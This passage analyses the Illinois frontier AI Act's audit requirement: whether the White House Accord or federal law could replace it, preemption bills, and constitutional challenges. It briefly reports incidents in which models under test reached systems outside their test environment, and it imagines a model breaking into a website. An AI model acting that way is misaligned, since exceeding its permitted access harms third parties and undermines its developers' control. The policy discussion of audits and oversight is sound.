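- The developer's summary is noticeably more favorable than the report.
- The next year's report contains the same recommendations, with no account of what the developer did about them.

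## Whether federal rules could replace or block the audit

Section 17 of the Act lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the Illinois requirements, including the audit. No federal rule seems to qualify yet, and the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is far from equivalent. Congress could also override the Act, or a court could rule all or part of it unconstitutional. Neither had happened by early December 2026, and nobody appeared to have sued over the Act.

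### How Section 17 works

In the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer switches to a federal rule in three steps:

1. The Agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, designates on its website one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet the section's conditions.
2. The developer declares to the Agency that it intends to comply with the Act by following a designated document.
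3. From then on, the Act treats the developer as compliant "to the extent that" it meets the federal standards.

The developer can later revoke its declaration, after which it must meet the Illinois requirements directly.

Section 17 lists four conditions for a federal document:

- It must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to those in the Act, or stricter.
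- It does not have to require developers to send those reports to Illinois.
- Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act.
- It must require large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting. The audit requirements must also be substantially equivalent to those in the Act, or stricter.

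The item about where the reports go is a permission, so a developer using a federal rule might report a dangerous incident only to the federal government. Illinois officials might learn of it later or not at all.

California's SB 53 has a similar clause for incident reporting. Illinois seems to have copied it, extended it to the whole Act and added the condition on audits. This may explain why Section 17 focuses so heavily on incident reports and doesn't mention frameworks or transparency reports.

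The Act doesn't define "substantially equivalent," so the Agency will have to use its judgment. A federal rule that required an audit every two years by a federally approved firm would be stricter than Illinois about who may audit but more lenient about how often. If a federal rule required annual audits but kept the reports confidential, a federal regulator might learn more than Illinois officials do now, while the public would learn nothing. The Agency could reasonably reject both rules, but Section 17 doesn't rank the features of an audit by importance.

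The Agency can designate only federal documents, so it can't designate California's or New York's law or the European Union's rules. Neither state's law requires an audit.

### What a developer would still owe Illinois

The phrase "to the extent that" leaves some doubt about how much of the Act a federal rule would replace. Suppose a designated rule covered audits and incident reports but didn't require a transparency report for each new model. On one reading, a developer that followed the whole federal rule would comply with the whole Act and could stop publishing transparency reports. On the other, the federal rule would replace only the duties it covered. The first reading fits the words "in compliance with this Act" slightly better, but the second fits the purpose better, since the legislature probably didn't mean to cancel a duty that has no federal equivalent.

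A developer that breaks a designated federal rule violates the Act. This could let Illinois enforce a federal document that has no penalties of its own. However, Section 25 doesn't list breaking a designated federal rule among the failures that carry a civil penalty.

The Attorney General could probably avoid that problem when the failure concerns an audit. If a developer declared that it would use a federal audit and then skipped it, the Act would no longer treat the developer as compliant with the audit requirement. The developer would again have to get an audit under Section 10(d), and Section 25 penalizes failing to do so.

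The Act also doesn't address a developer that changes its mind partway through a year. A company that expects a harsh federal audit might revoke its declaration in November and hire a new auditor under Illinois law. The Agency could limit this by setting deadlines in the declaration process, which the Act lets it design.

### The White House Accord

The most likely candidate for designation so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

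According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection under the Accord:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
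- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the White House published a set that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

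| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls under review. The auditors could point out vague standards early, but an auditor that helped write the standards would later assess its own work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

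### Whether Illinois could designate the Accord

Federal officials usually use "guidance document" to mean an agency's general statement of policy or interpretation that lacks the force of law. The Accord doesn't fit that description well because it is an agreement between the president and six companies. A company could reply that the Act doesn't define the term and that the Accord describes what frontier developers in general should do. If this were the only obstacle, the White House task force could remove it by publishing the same commitments as guidance.

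The conditions are a much bigger obstacle. The Accord fails the condition on incident reporting because none of its four layers requires a company to report incidents to any government. Its purpose overlaps with the Act's, since both cover several of the same dangers. But a company can follow the Accord without publishing a framework or a transparency report, so the Agency would have difficulty calling the two substantially equivalent.

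The Accord also doesn't meet the condition on audits. For incident reporting, Section 17 accepts a document that "imposes or states" standards, which leaves room for voluntary guidance, but for audits the document must *require* the developer to undergo them. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but a company that ignored it would break no law.

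Even voluntary guidance could arguably "require" an audit if nobody can meet its standards without one. Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated document, breaking the document's standards violates the Act, so the guidance would become binding in Illinois. This argument has some merit, because otherwise the reference to guidance documents would have little use. But the Accord still wouldn't qualify, because its audit provisions lack most of what Section 10(d) contains.

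Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the Accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she describes the gap accurately.

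| | The Accord | The Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Mandatory, with civil penalties |
| Who has agreed or must comply | Six companies | Every large frontier developer |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether safety controls work | Compliance with Section 10, plus internal controls |
| Rules on the auditor's independence | Must be independent, with no definition | No financial interest either way; pay can't depend on the results |
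| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's board | The public, the Agency and the Attorney General, with redactions |

An earlier set of federal rules is even less likely to be designated. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to discuss regulating frontier models, but the government has kept the resulting rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The Agency must name on its website any document it designates. It could hardly establish that a secret document was equivalent to the Act, and the public could not check its decision.

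### What the Accord's auditors will examine

An auditor under the Accord could examine more than one in Illinois, because its job is to find out whether a company's controls work. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it promised. Suppose a company has software that should stop its AI agents from breaking into other computers. An Accord auditor could set up 100 attempted break-ins and count how many the software stopped. An Illinois auditor might only have to confirm that the company installed the software and ran the tests listed in its framework.

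The Accord also covers some less serious events, asking companies to make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. If a model broke into a stranger's website during a test and hurt nobody, an Accord auditor should ask why the controls failed. The same event would often fall outside the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, and an Illinois auditor would examine it only if it was relevant to the framework or the company's public statements.

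But the Accord does not guarantee that an auditor will do such demanding work. The company chooses the scope and writes the internal standards. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Because the results go to a board committee, outsiders may never learn what the auditor left out.

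The Accord could still make the first Illinois audits better. A company that hires an auditor in December 2026 has a year before the Illinois requirement begins to find out which records are missing and what its staff can't explain. It could then keep the same auditor, if neither has a financial interest in the other. The auditor would have to do more work for Illinois, because evidence that a control works doesn't show that the company published an accurate transparency report or justified its redactions.

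Rugaber and colleagues quoted a sentence from the Accord that leaves room for stronger federal rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." A federal law that added incident reporting, annual audits and rules on independence might well qualify under Section 17, but the administration doesn't seem eager to write one. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

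### Bills in Congress

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call express preemption. Such a law could end the Illinois audit requirement even if it created no federal audit to replace it.

Congress has repeatedly considered blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to an automatically generated summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, the proposal would create no new regulatory bodies. If Congress followed it closely, the Illinois audit requirement could end without any federal agency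 taking over that oversight.

A bipartisan draft in the House "met withering criticism from key Democrats and Republicans," according to the Associated Press' June 2026 report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would override some state laws and wouldn't require evaluators to have a license. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

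Anthropic had supported SB 315 five months earlier. The two positions may be consistent, because the company said during the Illinois negotiations that it would prefer a single federal law. Its rewritten draft should show whether it wants to keep the Illinois audit until an equally strict federal one exists.

The exact wording of a preemption clause would decide what happens to the audit. Three possible clauses show the difference:

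| A federal law that overrides | Probable effect on the Illinois audit |
|---|---|
| Any state law that regulates the development of frontier models | Ends it, even if the federal law has no audit |
| State laws that conflict with the federal law | Leaves it in place, unless a developer can't obey both or the audit obstructs the federal law's purpose |
| State laws less strict than the federal law | Leaves it in place if the federal law has no audit or a weaker one |

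If Congress required a federal audit without overriding state laws, the Agency could designate the federal law under Section 17, and each developer could then choose to have a single audit under federal rules. Section 17 can't preserve the Illinois audit if federal law forbids it.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, which will have almost a year to act before the Illinois audit requirement begins. Governor Pritzker has said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation," Dougherty reported.

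### The executive order and the Justice Department

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that are more than "minimally burdensome," and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for expanding broadband access. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

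The order does not cancel any state law, because a president can't do that alone. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law, not just with the president's policy.

The department set up the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument wouldn't apply to the Illinois Act, because the Act doesn't regulate discrimination. In June the Associated Press reported that the White House had shown no sign of carrying out its threats to challenge a state's AI law in court or withhold money. The Colorado case is a partial exception, since the department joined a company's lawsuit instead of starting its own.

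The threat to grants may worry state officials more than a lawsuit does. The federal government allocated about $1 billion to Illinois under the broadband program, though the order targets only the part not needed for building networks. Illinois would have a good precedent if it lost money this way. In *City of Chicago v. Sessions* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled that the attorney general couldn't add immigration conditions to police grants without authority from Congress. The outcome for broadband money would depend on the terms of that program's own law.

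The order doesn't seem to have deterred Illinois. When the Associated Press asked Senator Edly-Allen about Trump's threat, she replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

### The argument from interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

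The best-known AI developers have their headquarters and do most of their safety work outside Illinois. A challenger could argue that Illinois is regulating how a California company tests models in California. Section 10 makes this argument easier because it has no territorial limit and covers even models that a company uses only internally.

The challenger has some support from *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit struck down parts of an Indiana law on vaping liquids as it applied to manufacturers in other states. The law regulated the design and cleaning of their factories and required them to hire security firms with qualifications so narrow that apparently only one firm in the country met them. SB 315 similarly requires out-of-state companies to hire an outside auditor with particular qualifications.

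Illinois has two good replies. Its conditions for auditors are far broader than Indiana's and don't favor local firms. The Supreme Court has since weakened the argument against regulating conduct in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

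The comparison is imperfect because California regulated the pork sold there, while the Illinois audit covers a whole company's conduct. A court could reduce this difference by applying the Act only to developers that do business in Illinois. The separate filing duty in Section 18 already has that limit.

A challenger could also argue under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) that the law's burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. An audit would probably cost a small fraction of the annual revenue of any company required to have one, and the state would weigh that cost against the risk of a catastrophe. The challenger could answer that nobody has shown how much an audit reduces that risk, but judges usually hesitate to overrule a legislature on such questions.

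Trade groups would probably repeat their warning about a patchwork of state laws, but that argument is weak while Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. Section 35 prevents a patchwork within Illinois by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago can't add its own audit requirement.

### The argument from compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people or companies speak. A developer could object more strongly to publishing the auditor's report than any other document the Act requires, because it has to post another firm's criticism on its own website.

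States have more freedom when they require businesses to disclose facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising. If it doesn't apply, the state may have to meet a much harder test.

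An audit report contains facts, such as the dates on which a company finished a test and released a model, but also judgments, such as whether senior staff have enough authority or whether a deviation is material. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois law that made sellers put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, partly because the sticker expressed an opinion about the games. A developer could compare the auditor's judgments to the sticker.

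Two rulings on California laws would also help a challenger, although they don't bind courts in Illinois. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against a requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In both cases, the state required companies to give opinions about controversial speech.

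Illinois could answer that the Act concerns physical harm and property damage, and that each developer chooses its own safety commitments. The state doesn't tell the auditor what to conclude, and the developer may publish its disagreement beside the report. Publicly traded companies have published auditors' opinions about themselves for decades. A more recent ruling on AI also favors the state. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused xAI's request to suspend a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

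The duty to publish is more vulnerable than the duty to have an audit, because hiring an auditor and giving it access to files is mostly conduct rather than speech. A general Illinois statute usually allows the rest of a law to survive when a court strikes down one part. A developer could therefore win the right not to publish the report and still have to pay for the audit. That would remove much of the public pressure on the developer, though the state might still receive its copy.

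### Who might sue

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, so challenging it in court would be awkward for them. Their support doesn't waive their constitutional rights, but a judge or customer might ask why they now object to a requirement they endorsed.

NetChoice is a more natural plaintiff because it opposed the audit and has sued many states over internet laws on behalf of members that include Google and Meta. xAI has also challenged AI laws in two states, and the Illinois Act probably covers xAI if it has trained a large enough model. The Justice Department could sue on its own, but it would be challenging a mandatory audit after the White House had asked the same companies to hire auditors voluntarily.

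A company can challenge the law in federal court before it is enforced if the company faces a credible threat of enforcement and would otherwise have to change its conduct or risk a penalty. The reporting and filing duties begin on January 1, 2027, so a lawsuit over them could come soon. A court might consider a challenge to the audit alone premature until companies start choosing auditors and spending money to prepare, which most will probably need to do during 2027.
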